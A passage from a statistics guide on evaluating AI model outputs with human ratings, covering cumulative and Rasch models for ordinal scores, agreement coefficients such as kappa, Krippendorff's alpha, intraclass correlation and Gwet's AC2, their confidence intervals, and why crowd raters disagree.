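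Kaiser and Lepinteur also reanalyzed thousands of published results on well-being. A plausible relabelling could reverse the direction of about 25 percent of them, or about 60 percent if extreme relabellings are allowed. But of the results originally significant at the 0.1 percent level, roughly 95 percent stayed significant at the 5 percent level under any relabelling. This supports the claim that means are adequate for large, precisely measured differences.

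The relative sizes of effects were much less stable. A study of AI models could therefore be right that two updates both improved intent alignment but wrong that one helped twice as much as the other.

### Cumulative models

A cumulative model estimates the sizes of the steps between scores instead of assuming that they are equal. It supposes that a rater judges how well a response does what the user meant on a continuous scale. Researchers see only the score, not this judgment. Four thresholds divide the hidden scale into five regions, and the rater gives the score for the region in which the judgment falls.

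The hidden scale has no natural unit, so researchers usually give the judgments for a baseline AI model a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the probit version, the judgments follow a normal distribution. In an example from Syiem and Velloso, 10 percent of ratings are 1s. Ten percent of a standard normal distribution lies below −1.28, so the threshold between 1 and 2 is −1.28. Another 15 percent are 2s, so 25 percent of ratings are 2 or lower, and the threshold between 2 and 3 is −0.67.

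The table extends their example to all five scores. The last column shows what happens if a second AI model's responses are better by 0.5 on the hidden scale.

| Score | Upper threshold | Baseline model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.28 | 10% | 4% |
| 2 | −0.67 | 15% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 25% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 30% | 33% |
| 5 | none | 20% | 37% |

The formula behind the last column is

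*P*(score ≤ *k*) = Φ(*τ*ₖ − *μ*)

where *τ*ₖ is the threshold above score *k*, *μ* is the AI model's average on the hidden scale, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. In practice, the software works backward. It takes the ratings of both AI models and finds the thresholds and the value of *μ* that fit them best. It can also add effects for prompts and raters, as in the mixed-effects models in the previous section. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial on doing this with free software.

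The better model raises the mean rating from 3.35 to 3.90, a gain of 0.55. Three further improvements of 0.5 on the hidden scale would raise the mean by only 0.45, 0.31 and 0.19, because more and more responses would already be rated 5. If researchers compare only the means, the same improvement looks smaller in a strong model than in a weak one.

The logit version replaces the normal distribution with the similar logistic distribution, which makes the result easier to express. An odds ratio of 2 means that the better model has twice the other model's odds of scoring at or above any given point on the scale.

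### False alarms, misses and inversions

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, examined articles in three psychology journals that mentioned the word "Likert". Every article that analyzed ordinal data treated the data as metric, which assumes equal steps between categories. They then showed that this assumption can produce false alarms (finding a difference where none exists), misses (finding no difference where one exists) and inversions (finding a difference in the wrong direction).

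All three can occur when two AI models differ in how much their quality varies. Take the thresholds from the table and suppose that a steady model has a hidden average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Its mean rating is 4.35. An erratic model has a standard deviation of 2:

| Erratic model's hidden average | Its mean rating | Error when compared with the steady model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.89 | False alarm: equal on the hidden scale, but it looks worse |
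| 1.3 | 4.07 | Inversion: better on the hidden scale, but it looks worse |
| about 1.8 | 4.35 | Miss: much better on the hidden scale, but it looks equal |

The erratic model loses because its best responses can't score above 5, while its worst can fall to 1. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ordinal questions doesn't fix these errors, so a proper Likert scale has the same weakness. They also warn that an analysis that assumes equal steps can't reliably detect them.

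These are errors only if the hidden scale is what researchers care about. The erratic model's higher hidden average comes partly from responses far above the top threshold. But if a 5 means that a response does exactly what the user meant, it is unclear what a response far above that threshold would do better, so a researcher could reasonably prefer the steady model.

Cumulative models also depend on assumptions. The simplest kind shifts every threshold by the same amount, so it cannot produce shares that cross, as those of models A and B do. A more flexible kind lets the spread differ between AI models, but Bond and Lang (2019) show in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that unless the spreads are exactly equal, stretching the hidden scale can reverse the order of its averages. When the shares cross, no statistical method can determine which AI model is better on average without some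 assumption about distances.

### Detecting small differences

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, studied how evaluations of computer-written text can fail to detect real differences between systems. They used existing ratings to estimate how much raters and texts vary, then simulated studies comparing two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and three or ten ratings per text. They analyzed each simulated study with both a linear mixed-effects model and a cumulative probit model.

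In every setting, the cumulative model was more likely than the linear model to detect the difference. With 50 texts, it had about as much statistical power as the linear model with 100. Its advantage was largest when the difference was small and the ratings were noisy. For a typical difference between real systems, a study with 100 texts and three ratings each would generally need the cumulative model to reach 80 percent power.

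Halving the number of texts would be a large saving, but the simulation favored the cumulative model because Howcroft and Rieser generated the ratings from a model of that kind. They also ran only 100 simulated studies per setting, so each estimate of power could be off by up to about 10 percentage points. They never simulated two equal systems, so the power figures don't show how often each method would wrongly report a difference.

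In other recent studies, the choice of method made little difference. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), in which people rated the logical accuracy of comments, reached the same conclusions with cumulative models as with linear ones. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) suggests that the two methods should give similar results when few ratings are at the ends of the scale. Its seven-point quality ratings met that condition, with less than 21 percent at either end. Ratings of current AI models often don't meet it, because so many are 5s on a five-point scale.

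### Separating quality from severity

If the generous rater B in the invented table had rated mostly one AI model's responses and rater A mostly another's, the first AI model would have had an unfair advantage. Rasch models, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimate each rater's severity and each response's quality separately. The version for several raters is called a many-facet Rasch model. For a single question, its formula is

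log[*P*(score *k*) / *P*(score *k* − 1)] = *θ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

where *θ* is the quality of the response, *α* is the severity of the rater and *τ*ₖ is the difficulty of moving from score *k* − 1 to *k*. If a study asks several questions, the formula also subtracts a difficulty for each question.

Suppose a response has a quality of 1.0 and the step from 4 to 5 has a difficulty of 0.5. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of a 5 over a 4 are 1.0, so a 5 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 4. For a strict rater with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds are 0, so the two scores are equally likely. The software can attribute this difference to the raters only if their ratings overlap, directly or through other raters, and first-party ratings have no such overlap.

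In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied this method to human and AI raters of hate speech. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered the same questions about up to 5,990 of the comments.

The AI raters ordered the comments much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But all nine had lower severity than the median person, here meaning that they called comments hateful more readily. They applied the general label "hate speech" more freely than their overall severity would predict, but tended to be more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence. Asking the questions in reverse order made four of the nine significantly less likely to choose the more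 hateful answers.

Sachdeva and Boudol also found that some of the five-point scales didn't work as intended. Each step up a scale should be harder than the one before. If the step from 4 to 5 is easier than the step from 3 to 4, a 4 is never the most likely score at any level of quality, so raters tend to skip it. The AI raters' steps were badly out of order on three questions, including the one about violence. Krippendorff's alpha for that question was still 0.76, so the raters agreed well even though they didn't use the scale as intended. People had trouble with some of these scales too, and the creators of the collection had already reduced the genocide question to two options because human raters didn't use the original five in order.

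The same method can be applied to intent alignment by estimating the quality of a response instead of the hatefulness of a comment. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) used nearly the same formula for human and AI ratings of summaries. The severity estimates themselves can't be reused, since a rater who readily calls a comment hateful may be strict or lenient about a travel plan. The check on the order of the steps could be especially useful in a pilot study, because it can reveal an anchor that raters avoid. A severity estimate corrects only for a rater's general strictness, so it can't correct for a rater who misread one prompt.

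### Reporting the whole distribution

Researchers can avoid much of the dispute by publishing how many ratings each score received. The 24 invented ratings consist of one 1, three 2s, four 3s, seven 4s and nine 5s. Readers who think a 5 should count for more can recalculate the mean, and anyone comparing two models can check whether the same model has the larger share of ratings at or above each score.

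The share of ratings at or above a named anchor is a useful single summary figure because it doesn't depend on the distances between scores. Suppose a 4 meant that the user could use the response after a small correction. Sixteen of the 24 ratings, or 67 percent, were at least that high. The 95 percent Wilson interval, adjusted for clustering, runs from roughly 36 to 88 percent. The paper should also state whether it is counting ratings or responses, because the two shares can differ. Here, six of the eight responses, or 75 percent, got a 4 or higher from at least two of their three raters.

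Researchers should choose the anchor before they see the results, because someone who chose it afterward could pick the winner. Model B has more scores of 4 or higher than model A (60 percent to 50 percent), but half of A's scores are 5s and B has none. Publishing the results for both anchors tells readers more. A user who can quickly ask for another response might prefer A, which often scores a 5, while a company that sends responses to customers unchecked might prefer B, which never scores below 3.

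The share also discards information, since it treats a 1 the same as a 3. Howcroft and Rieser note that a simple test on the proportion of positive ratings may be enough to detect a large difference but could miss a small one. Researchers can report the share alongside a mean and a cumulative model, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does for ratings of how well labels fit a concept. Labels from an automated system got a 4 or 5 in 79 percent of ratings, compared with 63 percent for labels written by people. The odds ratio was 2.38 (95 percent credible interval 1.23 to 4.01), and the difference in means was 0.47 points (interval 0.28 to 0.65). All three measures favor the automated labels, so the conclusion doesn't depend on treating the steps as equal.

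## How agreement between raters is calculated

If one rater gives four responses a 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a second rater gives them a 1, 2, 3 and 4, the raters never choose the same score but rank the responses identically. If both raters give every response a 5, they agree perfectly, but their ratings can't show whether any response is better than another.

Agreement means raters give the same response the same score. Reliability means the ratings distinguish better responses from worse ones despite noise in individual judgments. Papers on AI often use "inter-rater agreement" for both, and several common coefficients combine the two.

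### Exact and near matches

The simplest measure is the share of rater pairs who give a response the same score. In the table of invented ratings, three raters form three pairs for each of eight responses, or 24 in total. Eight of them (33 percent) match exactly and another 14 differ by one point, so 92 percent are within one point. In the other two pairs, raters A and B differ by two points on responses 5 and 7.

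Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Two ratings drawn at random from the whole table, regardless of which responses they belong to, would match 24 percent of the time and fall within one point of each other 62 percent of the time. The raters did better than chance on both measures, but the 92 percent figure is less impressive when compared with 62 percent.

### Kappa

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects the exact matches of two raters for chance:

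κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matches and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each rater had given their own scores in random order. Raters A and B match on four of the eight responses, so *p*ₒ is 0.50. Each gave three 5s, so the probability that both give a 5 by chance is 3/8 × 3/8. Adding the corresponding products for the other scores gives a *p*ₑ of 0.27 and a kappa of 0.32.

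Raters B and C give the same score only once, and their kappa is −0.19, which is worse than chance. Yet their scores never differ by more than one point. Cohen's kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as disagreeing just as much as a 1 and a 5, so it is a poor measure for ordered scores.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near matches. With linear weights on a scale of *q* points, scores *j* and *k* get a credit of 1 − |*j* − *k*|/(*q* − 1). *ragR* (2026), a software package for testing AI systems that look up documents, uses this rule on a three-point scale, where neighboring scores get half credit. On a five-point scale, they get 0.75. Quadratic weights square the fraction, so neighboring scores on a five-point scale get 0.94 and only large differences lose much credit. Raters B and C have a weighted kappa of 0.24 with linear weights and 0.60 with quadratic weights, so readers can't interpret a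 weighted kappa unless the paper names the weights.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters, who needn't be the same people for every response. It calculates *p*ₑ from everyone's scores together. For the invented table, *p*ₒ is 0.33, *p*ₑ is 0.27 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.09. Fleiss' kappa also ignores the order of the categories, so it suits the three classes of implied intent in Hota and Jokinen's first experiment better than scores from 1 to 5.

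### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same response. *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the study. If ratings of the same response differ as much as ratings of different responses, alpha is 0.

Alpha depends on how the researcher chooses to measure disagreement. With squared distances, a difference of one point counts as 1 and a difference of two points as 4. The 24 pairs in the invented table have an average disagreement of (14 × 1 + 2 × 4)/24 = 0.92. For two ratings drawn from the whole table, the average is 2.90. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.92/2.90 = 0.68. If every mismatch counted the same, alpha would be 0.12.

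Squared distances assume equal steps between scores. The ordinal version of alpha avoids this assumption by measuring how far apart two scores are in the ranking of all the ratings, and it gives 0.64 for the table. However, the weight of a disagreement then depends on how often each score was given. Most of the invented ratings are 4s and 5s, so those two scores lie eight ranks apart, while 1 and 2 lie only two ranks apart. After squaring, a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 1 and 2. In a study with mostly low scores, the reverse could be true. Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, criticizes these weights for depending on the sample and proposes fixed ones.

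Alpha can handle missing ratings, which is useful on crowd platforms, where workers drop out or rate different subsets. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which four observers should have judged 12 items, but 7 of the 48 judgments are missing. One item has only one judgment, which is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with. The other 40 judgments give an alpha of 0.74 if all mismatches count equally, 0.82 with ordinal distances and 0.85 with squared distances.

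Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for each response, so researchers must discard any response that is missing a rating. If five raters each skip half of 100 responses at random, only about three responses will have all five ratings. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) deleted half the data at random in three simulated studies. Krippendorff's alpha stayed within 1 percent of its true value on average, while Fleiss' kappa was more than 20 percent off in all three.

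Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Correlation* that alpha indicates reliability only when raters work independently from the same instructions, are interchangeable, and nobody knows the correct answers. Raters who have discussed their scores are not independent. Researchers should also leave gold questions out of the calculation, because their correct answers are already known.

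### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the ρ in the formula for the design effect:

ρ = σ²(responses) / (σ²(responses) + σ²(noise))

In the one-way version, the noise includes everything that makes ratings of the same response differ, such as some raters being more generous than others. For the invented table, the estimated variance is 1.09 between responses and 0.46 for the noise, so ρ is 0.70. This ρ is close to alpha with squared distances because the two are calculated in nearly the same way.

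James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, recommends the one-way version when a different random set of raters scores each response, as is usual on crowd platforms. If the same raters score everything, researchers can use a two-way version to separate differences in the raters' generosity from other noise, but they have to decide whether to count those differences as error. For the two raters at the beginning of this section, one of whom always scored a point lower, the correlation is 1.00 for consistency, which ignores the constant gap, and 0.77 for absolute agreement, which counts it as error. Consistency is enough for ranking responses, but not for reporting a model's average score.

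Papers use a shorthand such as ICC(1,1) for these versions. The first number is 1 for the one-way version, 2 for two-way absolute agreement and 3 for two-way consistency. The second is 1 for a single rating and *k* for the mean of *k* ratings. In the invented table, all three versions give a single-rating figure of 0.70 or 0.71 after rounding, because the raters' averages are close together. Using the mean instead of a single rating changes the figure much more than switching versions does.

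### Single ratings and averages

Averaging *k* independent ratings divides the noise variance by *k* but leaves the real differences between responses unchanged. With three ratings, the noise variance in the invented table falls from 0.46 to 0.15, and the reliability rises to 1.09/(1.09 + 0.15) = 0.88. The general rule is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

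ρ(*k*) = *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

| Reliability of one rating | Mean of 3 | Mean of 5 | Mean of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Average ratings can therefore be reliable even when individual ratings are not. In the invented table, one rater's score for a response has a typical error of about 0.7 points, while the mean of three raters' scores has an error of about 0.4. If single ratings had a reliability of 0.30, researchers would need ten per response for the average to reach 0.80.

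The same ratings could have a reliability of 0.70 for a single rating and 0.88 for the mean of each response's ratings, so two papers could report different figures and both be right. The figure should match how researchers use the ratings. The single-rating figure applies if they use each rating separately, for instance to train a model, and the figure for the mean applies if they compare response averages.

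The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it doesn't allow for a misreading that most raters share.

An AI model's overall mean rating can be precise even when reliability is low, because the noise in individual ratings largely averages out over hundreds of prompts and enough raters. Low reliability is a more serious problem for conclusions about particular responses, such as which of two is better.

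### When every response is good

The four best responses in the invented table, numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, received eight 5s and four 4s. Half of the rater pairs for these responses match exactly, up from a third in the full table, and every pair is within one point. But alpha for these four responses alone is −0.03, compared with 0.68 for the full table.

| | All eight responses | The four best |
|---|---|---|
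| Exact matches | 33% | 50% |
| Within one point | 92% | 100% |
| Observed disagreement, *D*ₒ | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Expected disagreement, *D*ₑ | 2.90 | 0.48 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.68 | −0.03 |

The raters differ less about these four responses, but the responses also differ much less from each other, which statisticians call restricted range. Observed disagreement falls by almost half and expected disagreement by five sixths, so hardly any of the remaining variation comes from the responses. Restricted range affects kappa and the intraclass correlation in the same way.

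Conversely, adding a response that all raters score low can raise alpha. If the researcher adds a recipe given in reply to a request for career advice, and all three raters give it a 1, alpha for the five responses is 0.92, although the ratings of the other four have not changed. This is a practical reason to leave gold questions out of the calculation. Removing a response can lower alpha even when raters disagree about it. Responses 5 and 7 drew the most disagreement, yet removing response 5 lowers alpha from 0.68 to 0.62 for the remaining seven, because it was one of only two clearly bad responses.

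Many current models get mostly 4s and 5s, so this problem affects ordinary studies. If a research team collects ratings of a weak model one year and a strong one the next, alpha may fall sharply even if the raters are equally careful. A reader who sees only the two alphas could wrongly conclude that the second group of raters was incompetent.

The alpha of −0.03 correctly indicates that these ratings are almost useless for picking the best of the four responses. For judging whether the model usually does what users want, the ratings support a mean of 4.67, provided that the raters would have given a bad response a low score. Twelve ratings of good responses can't show whether they would. Researchers can test this by having the same raters judge some responses from a much weaker model and reporting that result separately.

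### Gwet's coefficient and the argument over it

Kilem Gwet proposed a different correction for chance, arguing that kappa and alpha wrongly treat all the ratings as if chance could have produced them, when at most a small share are guesses. If raters give nearly every response a 5, it is probably because the responses are good. Gwet's expected agreement is therefore highest when raters use all scores equally often, as people clicking at random would, and falls as the ratings concentrate on a few scores.

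The version for unordered categories is AC1, and AC2 adds weights for near matches. Both use the same formula as kappa, with an expected agreement of

*p*ₑ = *T*/(*q*(*q* − 1)) × Σ *π*ₖ(1 − *π*ₖ)

where *π*ₖ is the share of ratings with score *k*, *q* is the number of scale points, and *T* is the sum of the weights for every possible pair of scores. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, *T* is 18.75. For the four best responses, *p*ₑ is 18.75/20 × 0.444 = 0.42, the observed weighted agreement is 0.97, and AC2 is 0.95. For all eight responses it is 0.82.

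Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2026) report a similar real case in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset*. Two people rated AI-written explanations of fact-checkers' verdicts from 0 to 10. For coherence, their averaged scores differed by 0.46 points on average, and 92 percent of the pairs were within one point. Alpha was −0.043, but AC2 was 0.822. Hüsünbeyi and colleagues attribute the low alpha mainly to the narrow range of scores and small practical differences. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which tests AI ratings of legal search results, also recommends AC2 because alpha can be "deceptively low" when most ratings fall in one category.

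Gwet's coefficient also did well in an experiment with known right answers. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), more than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers grouped the judgments into 384 sessions, each with 100 pairs of ratings, and varied the difficulty, the number of options and how often the same option was right. They estimated how much agreement came from guessing by counting how often two raters made the same mistake.

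Agreement not due to guessing averaged 0.56, compared with 0.60 for AC1 and only 0.24 for alpha. When one answer was right 99 percent of the time, alpha fell to 0.04, although agreement not due to guessing was still 0.56. Plain percent agreement tracked the differences between sessions best, explaining 84 percent of their variance, compared with 72 percent for AC1 and 31 percent for alpha. Zhao, Feng and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone relies on these findings.

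The experiment defined reliability as agreement that doesn't come from guessing. Alpha depends instead on the ability to tell responses apart, so the result doesn't settle which coefficient a rating study needs. The experiment also used bars, which have a correct length, and didn't test ordered scores or AC2.

A high AC2 doesn't show that raters distinguished the responses, or even that they read them. Suppose each of the three raters, without reading the four responses, rolled a die for each one and gave it a 4 for a roll of one or two and a 5 otherwise. On average, their ratings would have an alpha of about 0 and an AC2 of about 0.95, the same as the real raters'. AC2 would be high because their ratings would never differ by more than one point on a five-point scale.

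AC2 also depends on choices that papers don't always report. For the four best responses, it is 0.95 with quadratic weights and 0.81 with linear weights. These responses received only 4s and 5s, so if the software infers the scale from the data, it treats those scores as opposite ends of a two-point scale, and AC2 drops to 0.10.

AC2 is a useful summary of how close the scores are, but it doesn't solve the problem that restricted range causes for alpha. Ratings of four similar responses contain too little information for any formula to show whether raters can tell the responses apart.

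### Choosing a coefficient

Alpha or the one-way intraclass correlation is a sensible main measure of reliability for most crowd ratings from 1 to 5, along with the shares of exact and near matches. All values below are for the full invented table. Alpha and AC2 use squared distances or the equivalent quadratic weights.

| Measure | Value | Uses the order of scores | Missing ratings | Raters can change between responses |
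|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | −0.19 to 0.32, depending on the pair | No | Drops incomplete pairs | No |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.56 to 0.82, depending on the pair | Yes | Drops incomplete pairs | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.09 | No | Needs equal numbers per response | Yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.68 | Yes | Needs at least two per response | Yes |
| One-way intraclass correlation | 0.70 | Yes, assuming equal steps | Possible with suitable software | Yes |
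| Gwet's AC2 | 0.82 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The correlation between two raters can be perfect even when one always scores a point lower than the other, so James advises treating it as a measure of association rather than agreement.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Many papers describe a coefficient in words, usually with labels from a 1977 article by Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They recommended these bands as a guideline but acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

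Krippendorff sets stricter limits, advising researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. These limits began as a working rule in a 1969 study of television violence that he coauthored. Both rules are still in use. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies Krippendorff's limits to scores from five AI judges, whose alpha of 0.91 counts as strong.

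The label depends on the coefficient as well as the ratings, so very different ratings can receive the same label. By Landis and Koch's bands, agreement in the invented table is slight according to Fleiss' kappa, substantial according to alpha and almost perfect according to AC2. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, applied the bands to both coefficients. For one pair of raters, kappa was 0.565 (moderate) and AC1 was 0.757 (substantial). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes using the bands for both as inappropriate, because they were meant for kappa and the two coefficients aren't comparable.

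*Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) had three people rate search results on a six-point scale and describes both an alpha of 0.81 and an intraclass correlation of 0.84 as "almost perfect". It says the intraclass correlation measures "absolute consistency", but its formula is the two-way version for consistency, which ignores whether one rater scores higher than another by a constant amount. The alpha takes such differences into account, so the two figures measure different kinds of agreement.

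A fixed cut-off also can't account for restricted range. In the invented table, removing response 5 moves alpha from just above Krippendorff's lower limit to below it. Zapf and colleagues warn against general cut-offs because the coefficients depend heavily on how often raters use each category. A standard based on the study's purpose would be better. For example, if researchers want averages of five ratings per response to have a reliability of 0.80, single ratings need a reliability of only about 0.44, according to the Spearman–Brown formula.

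### Intervals for coefficients

An agreement coefficient is an estimate from a sample, so it needs its own confidence interval. The one-way intraclass correlation for the invented table is 0.70, but the standard interval, which assumes normally distributed ratings, runs from about 0.34 to 0.92. Eight responses are too few to tell whether the raters' agreement is mediocre or excellent.

Confidence intervals can be wide in real studies too. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's responses to people who had described their troubles on Reddit. Two clinically trained experts rated 60 of the responses for how far they soothed the user, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the user's own view. The study used quadratically weighted kappa to measure how well the experts agreed.

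| What the experts rated | Kappa | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.90 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.39 to 0.85 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.64 |

The interval for endorsing extends from slight to substantial agreement. The estimate of 0.40 counts as fair agreement, but the data are also compatible with agreement barely above chance. The researchers deliberately included responses with both low and high endorsement, so restricted range probably does not explain the low figure. There were 60 responses, three to each of 20 Reddit posts. If the interval treats them as independent, it is probably too narrow.

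On endorsing, AI judges agreed better with the average of the two experts' ratings (0.63 and 0.65) than the experts did with each other. Chi and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the judges outperformed the experts, because averaging removed some of the noise in each expert's ratings. If the reliability of one expert's rating is roughly 0.40, the reliability of their average is 0.57 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

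Gwet proposed a way to account for uncertainty when assigning labels such as "fair" or "slight" to an agreement coefficient, and *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices?* applies it to survey answers. The researcher starts from the highest band, adds up the probabilities that the true coefficient lies in each band, and assigns the label of the first band where the total reaches 95 percent. By a rough calculation from its interval, the kappa of 0.40 would fall from fair to slight.

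The bootstrap also gives confidence intervals for agreement coefficients if it resamples whole responses. Zapf and colleagues simulated 81 scenarios and found that these intervals contained the true value nearly 95 percent of the time for both alpha and Fleiss' kappa, especially with 200 items. Results were somewhat worse with three raters than with five or ten.

Two other common methods produced intervals that missed the true value too often. One is Krippendorff's own bootstrap, which draws pairs of ratings instead of whole responses. Its intervals typically contained the true value only about 60 percent of the time. The other is the standard variance formula for Fleiss' kappa. Gwet explains in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss' Generalized Kappa* that researchers misuse this variance, which can't be used to measure precision. Some widely used statistics programs still include it.

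The confidence interval for an agreement coefficient, like that for a mean, should be wider for claims about new raters. When Gwet analyzed Krippendorff's example with 12 items and four raters, the interval for alpha ran from 0.42 to 1 for the same raters and from 0.31 to 1 for new ones.

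## How far crowd raters agree, and why they disagree

Raters who judge AI-written text usually agree more than they would by chance, but often only slightly more. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) reports one of the lower figures. Workers on Prolific read 175 pairs of conversations in which an AI system helped a simulated user choose a hotel or restaurant. For each pair, two workers said which system the user would have found more satisfying, or chose "About the same". They gave the same answer 47.4 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent expected by chance (kappa 0.189). When neither worker chose a tie, they agreed 65.1 percent of the time (kappa 0.304). Part of that increase comes from leaving out ties, which removes many of the pairs that were hardest to tell apart.

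Agreement was higher in two older studies. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017), three crowd workers scored each of 2,460 computer-written utterances about restaurants and hotels. The intraclass correlation was 0.45 overall, but differed between datasets and was lower for one of the three systems. In Meta's evaluation of its chatbot, reported in *Llama 2* (2023), three raters compared models' responses to each of about 4,000 prompts. Gwet's AC2 for helpfulness ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on which models they compared.

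*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) and *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), two papers on replacing raters with AI, also report human agreement for existing datasets. The table adds three of those datasets and *LUNAR* (2026), in which two people rated how human-like the queries in a test collection sounded.

| Study or dataset | Task | Scale | Raters | Per item | Agreement |
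|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novikova and colleagues, 2017 | Utterances about restaurants and hotels | 6 points | Crowd workers | 3 | Intraclass correlation 0.45 |
| SummEval, 2021 | Summaries | 5 points | Experts | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.60 |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Helpfulness of chatbot responses | 7 points | Meta's human evaluators | 3 | AC2 0.37 to 0.55 |
| MT-Bench, 2023 | Better of two chatbot conversations | 3 options | Experts | About 2 | Fleiss' kappa 0.49 |
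| LGBTeen, 2024 | Emotional support for queer youth | 5 categories | Experts | About 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.53 |
| *LUNAR*, 2026 | Human-likeness of queries | 5 points | Two annotators | 2 | AC1 0.67 |
| Shoaeinaeini and colleagues, 2026 | More satisfying of two conversations | 3 options | Prolific workers | 2 | Kappa 0.19 |

The coefficients in the last column can't be used to rank these studies, because they correct for chance agreement differently. For example, the raters in *LUNAR* gave average scores of 4.79 and 4.73. They matched exactly 72.9 percent of the time and never differed by more than one point. If nearly all their scores were 4s and 5s, Krippendorff's alpha for the same ratings would be about 0.3, less than half the reported AC1.

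Comparing datasets is fairer when they all use the same coefficient. Omar and colleagues calculated alpha for all 20 of their datasets. Most of the datasets on preferences between AI outputs had values below 0.2, similar to the 0.19 in CrowdRAG-25. MultiPref, a collection of preferences between text responses, reached 0.28.

Average scores are more reliable than single ratings. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people scored AI interpretations of text from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation for a single rating was between 0.49 and 0.55, depending on the question. The average of three ratings would therefore have a reliability of 0.74 to 0.78.

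### Finding the cause

A coefficient of 0.3 shows that raters disagree but not why, and the best remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | Evidence that would identify it | Do more raters help? |
|---|---|---|
| Careless raters | They miss gold questions and change their scores when they rate the same response again | Somewhat, but random clicks still pull the mean toward the middle of the scale |
| Unclear instructions | Raters explain their scores by different rules, and clearer wording raises agreement on new responses | The mean becomes more precise, but it still mixes answers to different questions |
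| Responses that are too alike | Careful experts disagree too, and raters choose many ties if they can | Yes, if a small difference is worth detecting |
| Ambiguous prompts | Raters describe different intentions, and agree more after reading the user's own statement | Not if most of them misread the user |
| Different preferences | Raters repeat their own scores but differ from each other, even when the prompt and instructions are clear | They show how opinion is divided, but they don't make people agree |

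Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to test for, and its effect on the mean is predictable. If one in five ratings on a five-point scale is a random click, a true mean of 4.5 becomes 4.2. Recruiting more raters doesn't correct this error, so it is better to replace the careless ones.

The other causes are easy to confuse. If two raters give a response a 2 and a 5, they may have read the prompt differently, applied different rules or wanted different things. Researchers can help tell these causes apart by asking a few raters to write down what they think the user wanted before they score the response, and then to explain their score. If their accounts of the intention differ, the prompt is the likely problem. If the accounts match but the raters explain their scores by different standards, the anchors probably need revising.

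Some of the CrowdRAG-25 response pairs were too alike. The same problem could explain why agreement in Meta's evaluation varied with the models being compared.

Agreement also varies with the score. Elangovan and colleagues found that SummEval ratings were more consistent for summaries with a median score of 1 or 5 than for those in the middle, where only about 60 percent of ratings matched the median. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because with three ratings a median of 5 requires at least two 5s, while a median of 3 can come from a 2, a 3 and a 4. People may well also find extreme cases easier to judge.

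### When each team has its own rules

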